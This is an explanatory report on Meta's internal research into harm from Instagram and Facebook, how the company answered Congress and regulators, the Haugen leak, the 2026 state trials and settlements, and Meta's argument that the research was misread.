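# Meta's internal research on harm, its delayed disclosure to regulators, and what follows for AI developers

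## The research, the overseers and how the findings came out

Meta Platforms, called Facebook until October 2021, is the American company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its staff have long studied how its apps affect users, and from 2018 that research included how Instagram affected teenagers and how a redesign of Facebook's feed changed what people saw. The company kept most of this research private. Outsiders know of it mainly because Frances Haugen, a product manager who left in 2021, copied and passed on thousands of internal documents, and because plaintiffs in later lawsuits obtained many more. Meta denies that it hid dangers from the public or built its apps to hook children. In August 2026 it settled the largest group of those lawsuits for up to about $18 billion, without admitting liability.

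### Who did the research, and why

In this report, an internal finding is a result about a product's effects that a company's own staff or contractors produced and that the company has not published. At Facebook, several groups produced such findings. Researchers attached to Instagram ran surveys and focus groups with teenagers. Data scientists ran experiments in which only some users got a changed version of an app. "Integrity" teams, including one that Haugen worked on, looked for ways people abused the products.

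The documents are as varied as the teams. Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, has described several that Haugen took, including a 2020 slideshow summarizing surveys and focus groups on Instagram and teenage girls, and a thread from an internal discussion board. In the thread, a Facebook researcher estimated that 70% of reported "adult/minor exploitation" on the platform traced back to People You May Know, the feature that recommends new friends, and a colleague suggested turning it off for children. Lawyers for Tennessee later showed a jury a 2017 document in which product managers wrote that notifications and infinite scroll were "inherently at odds with well-being", according to Reuters' *Meta disregarded its own research on teen harm, Tennessee tells jury*. These documents are different kinds of evidence, though attorneys general and reporters tend to call them all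 "Meta's own research". Critics can inspect a survey's sample and questions, but the discussion-board post is one employee's estimate and the product managers' document is an informed opinion.

Meta maintains that it did the research to understand how people use its products and never set out to establish whether Instagram causes mental disorders, according to Outlook India's *Inside The Tennessee Trial Challenging Meta's Teen Safety Claims*. Its lawyer Kevin Huff told the Tennessee jury that the documents prove the company looks for problems so that it can fix them. Meta also had a commercial motive. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified in the same trial that protecting children also protects the company's profits, as Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reported. None of these purposes required an audience outside the company, and the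 researchers wrote for colleagues who could change the product.

### Who could ask for it

An overseer, in what follows, means a body outside the company with power to question or constrain it. Five matter here.

- Congress can hold hearings and compel witnesses and documents by subpoena. It cannot fine anyone for a bad product.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It also enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.
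- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed companies tell their investors.
- A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who can investigate companies and sue them under consumer protection law. Attorneys general did most of the work in this story.
- Courts decide the suits, and along the way they decide which documents a company must produce and which the public may see.

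None of the five supervised Meta's research the way a bank examiner supervises a bank's books. US law imposed no general duty to hand such research to anybody, though a few laws come close enough to imposing one that they need checking.

Securities law requires a listed company to tell investors about material facts and risks, but a survey of how teenagers feel about their bodies is material only if it bears on the business, and the company makes the first judgement on that. The reporting duties in the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook concern privacy. The FTC can also order companies to answer written questions, and in December 2020 it asked nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, about effects on children and teenagers. Under this power, a company doesn't have to disclose anything until the FTC asks. Makers of physical consumer goods must report serious hazards to the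 Consumer Product Safety Commission, but that rule has not covered apps.

Consumer protection law comes closest to requiring disclosure. A deception claim alleges that a company's statements were false or likely to mislead, and a statement can mislead through what it leaves out. The Straits Times' *Meta faces Tennessee trial over allegations that Instagram was designed to be* reports that Tennessee's suit rested partly on this kind of claim, alleging that Meta had failed to disclose extensive research showing that Instagram could harm teenagers. Meta therefore had no duty to volunteer its findings to an overseer, but it had to avoid misleading the public while it held them and to answer when an overseer with legal power asked. The duty to answer is limited in practice because an overseer needs some idea of what to ask for.

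### Five ways out

The leak came first and mattered so much because a leak doesn't require overseers to suspect anything beforehand. Haugen gave her documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress, and dozens of later child-safety suits drew heavily on them, according to Context. But leaks are selective, since an employee copies what she can reach and thinks important. Facebook complained that critics had taken the documents out of context and released annotated versions of some of them.

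An attorney general can use an investigative demand, an order much like a subpoena, to require documents before deciding whether to sue. The answers usually stay confidential, so an overseer may know of a finding for years while parents and outside scientists do not.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It covers much more than a leak because the plaintiffs choose the topics. Its main limit is attorney-client privilege, the rule that confidential communications made to obtain legal advice need not be disclosed. If a company's lawyers help handle research, the company may claim privilege over some of their correspondence with the researchers. The crime-fraud exception removes this protection where a client used the legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over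 Social Media Harms* reported that the federal judge in Oakland approved the states' settlement and, on the same day, raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege.

Documents obtained in discovery often reach the court under seal and stay confidential until the court unseals them, or releases them to the public. Courts tend to unseal filings and exhibits in bursts, and the first to appear is often a plaintiff's brief, in which lawyers have picked the most damaging sentences out of long documents.

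Testimony at trial is the last route. Lawyers show documents to jurors, and the people who wrote or received them answer questions in open court. This is the only route by which the company's explanation comes out alongside the document and under cross-examination. Findings come out this way only if the case goes to trial instead of settling.

This history involves two kinds of delay. Detection delay is the time between an event or effect and the company learning of it. Disclosure delay is the time between the company learning of it and an overseer learning of it. Suppose an app began to make some users miserable in 2015, the company first asked them about it in 2018, and a regulator heard the answer in 2021. Each delay would be three years. More research shortens detection delay, but only a leak, a demand or a reporting rule shortens disclosure delay.

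The date a finding becomes public is a poor guide to how long its disclosure was delayed. The Tennessee jury saw the 2017 document in July 2026, but the state's lawyers must have had it earlier to show it in court, so the delay in that case was at most nine years.

### From the leak to the courtroom

*The Wall Street Journal* began publishing its series on Haugen's documents in September 2021. Later that month Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, told a Senate hearing that eight in ten young people reported a neutral or positive experience on the app. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October.

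After the newspaper reports, a bipartisan coalition led by the attorneys general of California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont opened an investigation, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). It did not lead to a lawsuit until October 2023, when 33 states sued Meta together in federal court. Others, including Tennessee, sued in their own courts. The joint suit alleged that Meta had collected children's data illegally, had designed its apps in ways that drove excessive use, and had lied about their safety. The legal grounds listed in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) were COPPA and state laws, such as California's on false advertising and unfair competition, and did not include a duty to report research.

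Families and school districts also sued. By May 2026, about 2,400 cases against the social media companies were pending in one federal court in California and more than 3,300 in the state's own courts, according to NDTV's *YouTube, Snap Settle School District's Social Media Addiction Claims*. Courts handle this many cases by trying a few "bellwether" cases first, whose verdicts help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. A set of plaintiffs' filings in the federal litigation was unsealed in November 2025. The filings quoted internal documents that Haugen had not leaked, including accounts of an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a time.

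The first verdict in the 2026 trials came from New Mexico, whose attorney general had sued alone and whose investigators had posed as children online. On 24 March a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. The jury counted thousands of violations, which led to a penalty of $375 million, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. A second phase, decided by a judge alone, dealt with public nuisance and the cost of abating it. It added $567 million, bringing the state's total to the $942 million reported in The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026).

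A day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of the personal injury cases. It found Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded a combined $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted as a child. The companies asked for a new trial, arguing that they were shielded by Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June because the law does not address a company's own design choices, CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reported. The companies are appealing.

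The New Mexico verdict in March concerned what Meta told the public, and it comes closest to a finding that the company concealed what it knew. The Los Angeles verdict, the same month, concerned whether the design of two apps harmed one person. Neither jury had to decide whether Instagram harms teenagers on average, which was the subject of much of the internal research.

Tennessee's trial opened in Nashville on 27 July, with seven weeks set aside, and Meta began its defence there on 20 August. The largest case, brought by 29 of the original 33 states, went to trial on 18 August in federal court in Oakland before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She had earlier mostly refused to decide the case for either side on written filings alone, and she had called an advisory jury, whose verdict guides the judge but does not bind her, as Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*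 reported. All 29 states pressed the children's data claims, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey added claims under their own laws.

The Oakland jury had heard only part of the evidence when the parties filed a settlement on 26 August, which the judge approved within hours. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company publicly acknowledged, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying in defence of the company's record, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not yet appeared.

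The settlement was a consent judgment, which a court enters as an enforceable order, usually without an admission of liability. Meta denied the allegations and admitted nothing. It agreed to default time limits and night-time blocks for users under 18, an independent auditor, and an injunction against misleading statements about its safety features. The deal covered the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Tennessee was one of the 47 states, so its case ended without a verdict from the Nashville jury. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* notes that the court in Oakland cancelled a September deadline for filing exhibits. Of the three state cases over young users that reached a jury in 2026, only New Mexico's produced a finding.

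### Why the settlement has three totals

News reports put the August settlement at $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. ComplexDiscovery traced the differences to what each figure covers.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | CNBC, from the court filing | The child-safety settlement with 51 attorneys general |
| $17.1 billion | Several attorneys general | The same, plus about $459 million for older privacy claims |
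| About $18 billion | Meta | Agreements with 52 attorneys general, Texas included |

The privacy claims concern Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained the data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. These claims have nothing to do with teenagers, but six states settled them in the same package, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026). Texas had never sued Meta over child safety and made its own deal, worth $1.05 billion or, if YouTube and TikTok accept the same terms, $1.335 billion. The reported sums nearly add up. ABC Color's *Florida solicita una orden judicial temporal contra Meta por generar adicción* (2026) gives the base figure as $16.68 billion. Adding the privacy claims brings that to $17.14 billion, and adding the lower Texas sum brings it to $18.19 billion. ComplexDiscovery cautions that the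 published papers do not fully explain how the totals fit together.

Meta will pay up to $18 billion over ten years, of which about $12.7 billion is firm. The other $5.3 billion or so is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay a matching amount. Reuters, in CNA's *Florida asks court to force Meta to change Facebook, Instagram for teens*, put the full total at three to four months of the company's profit.

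### What has happened since

Florida had helped to lead the original investigation, but it refused the settlement. On 7 October its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge in Pasco County for a temporary injunction that would make Meta remove users under 14 and switch off features such as infinite scroll for teenagers while the state's suit continues. The 85-page motion relies on internal documents. WLRN's *Florida taking next step against Instagram after rejecting nationwide settlement* (2026) reported that Uthmeier contrasts Meta's assurances to Congress that it removes children under 13 with an internal admission that it lacked a "U13 classifier", software to identify them. No court has yet ruled on that reading of the document.

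New Mexico, the other state outside the deal, won a far larger sum in October, when a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The award came from a 2021 suit, separate from the child-safety cases, over Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's statements about privacy and content moderation. In September, jurors had found most of the challenged statements misleading but rejected the state's claim that Meta had lied about removing harmful content, according to International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*. Meta's lawyer pointed out that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. The award is on hold while Meta appeals.

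The private cases have mostly ended before anyone could testify. The first school district due for trial, Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, sought more than $60 million for a 15-year mental health programme. Associated Press' *Meta settles social media addiction case brought by rural Kentucky school district* (2026) reported that it settled with Meta and the other companies in May on undisclosed terms, leaving about 1,200 districts still suing. R.K.C., a plaintiff whose Los Angeles trial was due in the summer, dropped his claims against Meta without a settlement. The next Los Angeles trial combined the cases of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with S.J. days before jury selection and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after it began, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November.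 Zuckerberg and Mosseri had been due to testify later that month.

Meta paid two teenagers a total of $7 million, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, whom Morris cites in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. About 9,800 cases against the four big social media companies were still pending in November, about 2,000 of them from school districts. The August settlement does not bind those plaintiffs, who keep their own right to discovery.

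## The case that Meta hid what it knew

Haugen, the state attorneys general and the whistleblowers who followed her argue that Meta's leaders received findings that the apps harmed some users, that the company reassured overseers who asked about such harm, and that the public relied on those reassurances. This accusation goes beyond keeping research private. On the eve of the Oakland trial, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, said Meta "concealed what it knew about the harm its products cause young people" for the sake of profit. His statement appears in the California Attorney General's office's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026). Emails, letters and transcripts now document much of the argument, but the claim that the public relied on Meta's answers still rests on inference.

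### What the executives received

In April 2019 Facebook's vice president of research emailed Zuckerberg to propose spending more on users' well-being. A U.S. Senate (2023) letter identifies the vice president as David Ginsberg. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General, summarizing the states' unsealed complaint, quotes him as citing "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook's average net effect on well-being was "slightly negative". The states allege that the company's leadership refused to provide the money.

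The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites what appears to be the same email. Mosseri received a copy of the email, which included statistics on problematic use, Meta's term for use that people feel unable to control and say harms their lives. Zuckerberg received research on the same subject in a second 2019 email. When lawyers later asked him under oath whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for "a meaningful portion of its users", he answered "Yes."

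These messages are better evidence than a slide deck because they clearly reached the top of the company. But they are narrower than the accusation. Ginsberg wrote about "scientific evidence", which suggests published studies at least as much as Facebook's own, and about Facebook users in general rather than teenagers on Instagram. Zuckerberg's "Yes", as the court quotes it, does not establish when the company knew.

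The evidence on teenagers comes mostly from the documents Haugen copied. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that top executives had reviewed Instagram's research on teenagers and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. This doesn't establish which results he saw. Davis, the head of safety, told senators that Zuckerberg paid attention to "a lot of the impact research" but that she didn't remember discussing this research with him. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Davis whether she had been aware of the body-image findings before the newspaper published them, and she said "Yes, I was", according to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).

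The states' complaint also describes a decision Zuckerberg made himself about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Staff consulted 21 outside experts, and Instagram's head of public policy told him the experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject, dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic" and vetoed a ban. The experts gave opinions, so the episode is better evidence that he overrode a warning than that he suppressed a research result.

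Zuckerberg received two more messages while Congress was already asking questions. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran Facebook's global affairs, forwarded him a request from Instagram's well-being team for more investment. Clegg wrote that the work had become "increasingly urgent" and that politicians in several countries were worried about young people's mental health (Fortune, 2024). The emails that Senator Richard Blumenthal's office later released appear to include no reply, and Clegg tried again in November with a smaller plan.

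On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg, Mosseri and two other executives about harmful experiences on Instagram. He wrote to Mosseri again on 14 October. In the U.S. Senate letter of 2023, six senators concluded from these emails that the executives knew over half of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience each week. The emails are relevant to what Mosseri told Congress in December 2021, but not to what Zuckerberg told the House in March 2021, before they were sent.

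### Questions and answers

Congress began asking about children's mental health before Haugen's documents became public. On 25 March 2021, the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned Zuckerberg about it at *Disinformation Nation*, a hearing mainly about misinformation. The following Tuesday, four House Republicans asked Facebook, Twitter and Google for any studies the companies had done on the subject, NDTV reported.

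On 4 August Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee, wrote to Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2021). They asked what research Facebook had done, whether it had ever found negative effects or addictive use among young people, and whether it would release its results. They also asked whether the company had kept features, or increased the time teenagers spent in the apps, despite knowing of possible harm. Facebook's six-page reply on 17 August included none of its own studies.

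Wells and colleagues and the 2023 letter quote Zuckerberg's answers and Facebook's reply. The Senate Commerce Committee transcript contains Davis's answers, and the court's order quotes Mosseri's.

| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2021 | Whether Facebook had studied effects on children | Zuckerberg: "I believe the answer is yes" |
| 25 March 2021 | How social media affects children's mental health | Zuckerberg: using apps to connect with other people "can have positive mental health benefits" |
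| 4 August 2021 | Whether its research had ever found that its products can harm young people's mental health | Facebook: "not aware of a consensus" on how much screen time is too much |
| 4 August 2021 | Whether it would release the research | Facebook: the research is proprietary and "kept confidential" to promote frank discussion |
| 30 September 2021 | Whether it had internal research indicating that Instagram harms teenagers, particularly their body image | Davis: of people struggling with such issues, more found Instagram "helpful than harmful" |
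| 30 September 2021 | Whether it weighed users' mental health against its products' addictive nature | Davis: "I disagree with calling our product addictive" |
| 8 December 2021 | Whether the products are addictive | Mosseri: "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive" |

Zuckerberg's first answer in March was accurate, and overseers learned from it that research existed. His second covered only people who use the apps to connect with others. It may well be true of them, but he was asked about children and left out everything unfavourable. He also said the research on mental health was not "conclusive", according to MPR News' *5 takeaways from Big Tech's misinformation hearing* (2021). He may have believed that. Jonathan Haidt, a New York University psychologist who argues that social media harms teenagers, told Wells and colleagues that Zuckerberg had said much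 the same to him in private.

The August exchange is harder to excuse. The senators had asked whether Facebook's research had "ever found" a negative effect. In 2019 its researchers wrote on a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", summarizing research on girls who already had such issues. An honest short answer would have been "yes, for some users, by their own account". Blumenthal later told the Davis hearing that the company's reply was "simply untrue", which overstates it. The sentence about screen time was probably correct, but it answered a different question. He and Blackburn used a more accurate word, "evasive", in *Blackburn and Blumenthal Announce Probe Into Facebook Coverup*, from Senator Blackburn's office.

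By the time Davis testified, the newspaper had published the main findings, and she didn't deny them. Her written statement included unfavourable numbers, such as the 13% of lonely teenage girls who said Instagram made their loneliness worse. But she would not promise to publish the rest. Blumenthal, Senator Ben Ray Luján and Senator Ted Cruz all pressed her on it, and she told them the company was "looking to release" more.

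The answers about addiction conflict most directly with internal documents. A 2019 Instagram presentation on teenagers' well-being stated that "addiction is common on IG" and that older teenage girls were most likely to experience it. Mosseri's answer was specifically about what "the research suggests". Davis herself wrote an email describing "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction", although the court gives no date for it. The contradiction depends on whether teenagers calling themselves addicted is evidence that the product is addictive, which Meta disputes.

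Other alleged falsehoods are less well established. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025) accuses Meta of lying to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2020, after the committee asked in writing whether the company could tell if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with more depression and anxiety. The group campaigns against large technology companies and was summarizing the plaintiffs' brief, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

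Blumenthal also wrote in October 2021 that Davis "appears to have provided false or inaccurate testimony" about efforts to conceal research inside the company, according to Engadget's *Sen. Blumenthal says Zuckerberg needs to testify about Instagram and kids*. Davis had told him it was not her understanding that Facebook had locked employees out of the leaked documents, and had said she was the wrong person to ask. His letter (Blumenthal, 2021) cites a *New York Times* report that Facebook had restricted its internal message boards, but that report appeared two weeks after she spoke.

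### What Haugen and later whistleblowers added

Haugen's testimony on 5 October mattered mainly because senators could now check Facebook's answers against its own documents. Good Morning America (2021) reported that she accused Facebook of deceiving users and investors. At the same hearing, Blumenthal complained that Facebook still refused to disclose more, or even to tell Congress when it might decide whether to do so, according to the transcription service Rev (2021).

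Haugen also extended the charge beyond harm to teenagers. In March Zuckerberg had told the House that it was "not at all clear from the evidence or research" that social networks polarize people, according to The Washington Times (2021). Facebook had rebuilt its feed ranking in 2018 around Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a measure of comments, reactions and shares. Haugen testified that Zuckerberg had apparently seen options for removing MSI from the ranking, Good Morning America reported. At the Davis hearing, Senator John Thune had cited newspaper reports that the redesign rewarded outrage and that Zuckerberg resisted fixes for fear of losing engagement. This evidence contradicts Zuckerberg's answer less directly than the documents on addiction contradict Mosseri's, because an angrier feed does not necessarily make a country more polarized.

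In September 2025 six more whistleblowers alleged that Meta had censored, blocked and required the deletion of safety research, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (2025). If this is true, Meta is accused of preventing and destroying research as well as hiding it. Executives would not receive findings that the company had stopped its researchers from making, and overseers who asked for the research would get an incomplete set even if the company answered honestly.

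### Who relied on the answers

The senators were not reassured. The argument concerns parents and teenagers, few of whom watch congressional hearings, so the states try to connect the hearings to them through Meta's own communications plans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites internal documents about changing "parent sentiment", partly through "policy elites". In another internal document, Meta attributes a "growing perception among parents that Instagram is on the same side as parents" to its tools for limiting teenagers' time. An expert for the states argued that people rely heavily on what a company says about health and safety when the product is highly technical and the company knows far more than they do.

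All this is good evidence that Meta wanted parents to hear its message and believe it, but it doesn't show that any parent who heard Davis or Mosseri let a child keep the app as a result. Haidt is a more concrete example of someone who lacked the findings when he could have used them. In January 2020 Facebook invited him to its headquarters, where Mosseri and his staff described their work against bullying and social pressure. "It was not suggested to me that they had internal research showing a problem," he told Wells and colleagues. But he didn't rely on the briefing either, and warned his hosts that their efforts probably weren't enough.

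### Deceiving consumers and misleading investors

Under many state consumer protection laws, the states suing Meta must prove that a statement tended to mislead, but they don't have to produce anyone it misled. They gathered more than a hundred statements and argued that together these hid the risks of using the apps. In one, the company assured the BBC in 2018 that "at no stage" did wanting something to be addictive factor into its design.

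By Meta's count, 13 states also require some proof that the speaker knew a statement was false, which makes the emails to executives especially important legally. Meta argued that what some employees believed is not the same as what Zuckerberg, Mosseri or Davis knew. The states answered with messages those three had received or written.

Meta argued that its testimony to Congress was covered by the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people from liability for petitioning the government. The states replied that Meta had separately spread the same messages to the public. The judge let the deception claims go to trial without deciding whether any particular statement was deceptive, and the August settlement ended the case before she or the jury could decide.

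Haugen's second legal theory was that Facebook had misled its investors. She filed eight complaints with the SEC, contrasting the company's public statements with its internal documents. Teenagers' unhappiness alone might not count as material to investors, but a loss of users would. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation in the court record, teenagers who said the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. The presentation postdates Haugen's complaints, so it can't show what Facebook was keeping from investors in 2021. The SEC investigates in private, and no enforcement case is publicly known to have resulted from the complaints.

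Both theories require a statement. A court can compare what an executive said with what he knew and ask whether a listener would have been misled. To punish silence, it must first find a duty to speak, then decide what the company had to disclose, to whom and by when. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate one of the main securities fraud rules, but a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, can. The states' consumer claims work similarly. Meta's research is their evidence of what the company knew, and the alleged deception lies in what executives said while they knew it. If Meta had done the same studies and said nothing about safety, the states would have had far less basis for a deception claim, though they could still have challenged the design of the apps as unfair.

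### Whether leaks and lawsuits were the only way

Critics often add that Meta's findings came out only through leaks and lawsuits, which is nearly true of the research on Instagram and teenagers. Facebook released two of the studies itself the night before Davis testified, but Blumenthal already had both from Haugen.

Meta did publish other research on harm. Thune reminded Davis of a 2014 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found, in an experiment with about 700,000 Facebook users, that emotions can pass from one user to another. Davis claimed in her written testimony that the company had publicly discussed the strengths and weaknesses of social media for more than a decade, but the two studies she described there came from Harvard and the Pew Research Center.

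She had a better example in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, a 2019 paper by Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and a colleague at Facebook. Based on a survey of 20,000 American users, it estimated that at most 3.1% experienced problematic use. The Tech Oversight Project describes what looks like the same survey, but with another 55% of users classed as mildly addicted. If Facebook had the 55% figure and published only the 3.1%, as the plaintiffs contend, the paper would be a clear half-truth. The paper also made public part of what the company knew about problematic use, more than two years before Haugen's leak.

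Officials could have demanded the rest of the research sooner. Zuckerberg confirmed on 25 March 2021 that research existed, almost six months before the newspaper described it. The four House Republicans who asked for it were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena on their own. The Senate committee could, but Blumenthal and Blackburn sent a letter instead, which left Facebook free to answer as it liked. It was only after the leak that they announced they would seek more documents and testimony. Attorneys general had already objected to the planned Instagram for children and could have issued investigative demands. The FTC may have obtained some of the findings through the questions it asked in December 2020, though the public would not necessarily know.

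Facebook was open about its policy on sharing research. Mosseri told Wells and colleagues, "We don't send research out to regulators on a regular basis." Steve Satterfield, another executive, told Blumenthal that keeping research internal encouraged "free and frank discussion", according to Next TV's *Facebook Gets Bipartisan Beatdown in Senate Big Data Hearing*. Overseers had known for months that the research existed and had asked for it, but none is publicly known to have compelled Facebook to produce the studies of teenagers before Haugen supplied them.

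## Meta's case that its research was misread

Meta answers the charge of concealment by saying that its critics have misunderstood the research. It says its researchers asked modest numbers of users how they felt so that designers could improve the apps, and that journalists and lawyers then presented the answers as proof that Instagram harms teenagers. Facebook first made this case in September 2021, in two blog posts and two sets of annotated slides. In 2026 its lawyers made a legal version of this argument when they asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, a ruling that ends claims without a trial.

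### The rebuttal of September 2021

*The Wall Street Journal* published its article on Instagram and teenage girls on 14 September 2021. Newton (2021), Instagram's head of public policy, replied the same day in *Using research to improve your experience* that the newspaper had picked "a limited set of findings" and cast them in a negative light. But she wrote of the studies, "We stand by this research."

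Twelve days later, Facebook's head of research answered the article point by point in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). Raychoudhury argued that the slides highlighted the worst results because the researchers were looking for problems to fix in the app, and that the colleagues who read them knew the limits of the methods and did not need a caveat on every page. Some of the research "relied on input from only 40 teens", and none of it measured the causal effects of Instagram.

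Raychoudhury also disputed the best-known result, a 2019 slide's claim that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who said they had such issues, and about two-thirds of them said Instagram had helped or made no difference. The slide listed eleven other problems, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues. For each of these, more of the affected girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse.

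The *Journal* had also quoted a slide about teenagers blaming Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. The claim came from focus groups with 40 teenagers recruited because they were struggling. Raychoudhury complained that the newspaper had left out the same teenagers' view that Instagram's overall effect on them was positive.

Some outside scientists shared the company's caution. Michigan Public (2021) reported that large, peer-reviewed studies of young people's use of television, video games and social media had found few correlations with well-being. "It's mostly null," said Candice Odgers, a psychologist who works in the field. Mosseri had also told reporters in May 2021 that Instagram's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small", according to the *Journal* article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

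This is the best argument against the accusation of concealment. An executive who trusted the published studies could have read the 2019 slides and sincerely doubted that they showed harm. That doubt would justify telling Congress that the average effect was small, but it would not justify Facebook's evasive reply to the two senators in August 2021.

### What the annotations changed

On 29 September, the day before Davis testified, Facebook gave Congress the two slide decks at the centre of the dispute and published them with a note beside each slide. Two days earlier, a spokesperson had said the committee would get the full presentation but the company was still "evaluating" a public release, according to Axios' *Facebook contests coverage of Instagram teens research* (2021). Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research* reported that Facebook did not release the files until the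 *Journal* told the company it would publish them in an hour.

One deck, "Hard Life Moments", from November 2019, reports a survey of Instagram users in six countries. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains how some of the samples became so small. Each person answered yes or no to six randomly chosen questions about bad experiences in the past 30 days, whether on Instagram or anywhere else. Those who said yes at least once then answered detailed questions about one of the experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the detailed questions about body image, so "one in three" means fewer than 50 girls.

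The other deck, "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", had circulated inside the company a month earlier. It combined conversations with 40 teenagers and online surveys of more than 2,500 in the United States and Britain, according to Mac and Frenkel (2021), in *FB releases research on Instagram, downplays it on eve of hearing*. Facebook corrected a serious problem with this deck's figures in its notes. The *Journal* had reported that 6% of American and 13% of British teenage users with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Facebook pointed out that its researchers had excluded everyone who said none of their problems started on the app, which alone roughly doubled the percentages. Of all the teenagers who took the survey, 16 said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram.

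Facebook called this "about 1%", though with some 2,600 respondents it is nearer 0.6%. This lower figure is a share of all the teenagers surveyed, and it is low partly because most of them reported no suicidal thoughts. It is therefore of little use for understanding those who did.

The notes identified several similar mistakes. On three slides about social comparison, pressure and bullying, the researchers had apparently left out teenagers who said they had never experienced these things on Instagram, which inflated the share who felt bad. A slide about self-harm and suicide had two labels swapped. The notes also disclosed that the focus-group guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. That weakens the researchers' statement, quoted in the *Journal*, that teenagers blamed Instagram "unprompted", although the teenagers may have done so before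 the moderator asked the question.

These notes corrected points of method, and an outsider with the slides and the survey questions could check most of them. Other notes replaced the researchers' interpretation with the company's. The original headlines below appear as Mac and Frenkel reported them.

| Researchers' headline, 2019 | Facebook's note, 2021 |
|---|---|
| "But, we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls" | The causal language is "myopic", and the result describes only people who already reported the problem |
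| "One in five teens say that Instagram makes them feel worse about themselves" | The headline could have stressed Instagram's positive or neutral effect |
| "Teens who struggle with mental health say Instagram makes it worse" | Teenagers less satisfied with their lives are more likely than satisfied ones to say this |

Facebook also contradicted its researchers about the purpose of their studies. It wrote beside the slide listing the aims of "Hard Life Moments" that, "contrary to the objectives stated in this slide", the research was meant only to understand users' perceptions. It noted that the "Deep Dive" used the word "harm" throughout and added that "evaluating harm really isn't the purpose of the study". Mac and Frenkel wrote that the company had "chastised its own researchers". Facebook was right that these methods could not measure harm, but the researchers could still have been trying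 to learn about it. What they wrote in 2019 is better evidence of their aims than a note the company added the day before a Senate hearing.

The complaint against the *Journal* was also only partly fair. Raychoudhury wrote that the newspaper had not made explicit that "one in three" applied only to girls with body image issues. But the article sentence she quoted described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues", a qualification that Facebook's own researchers had left out of the slide's headline.

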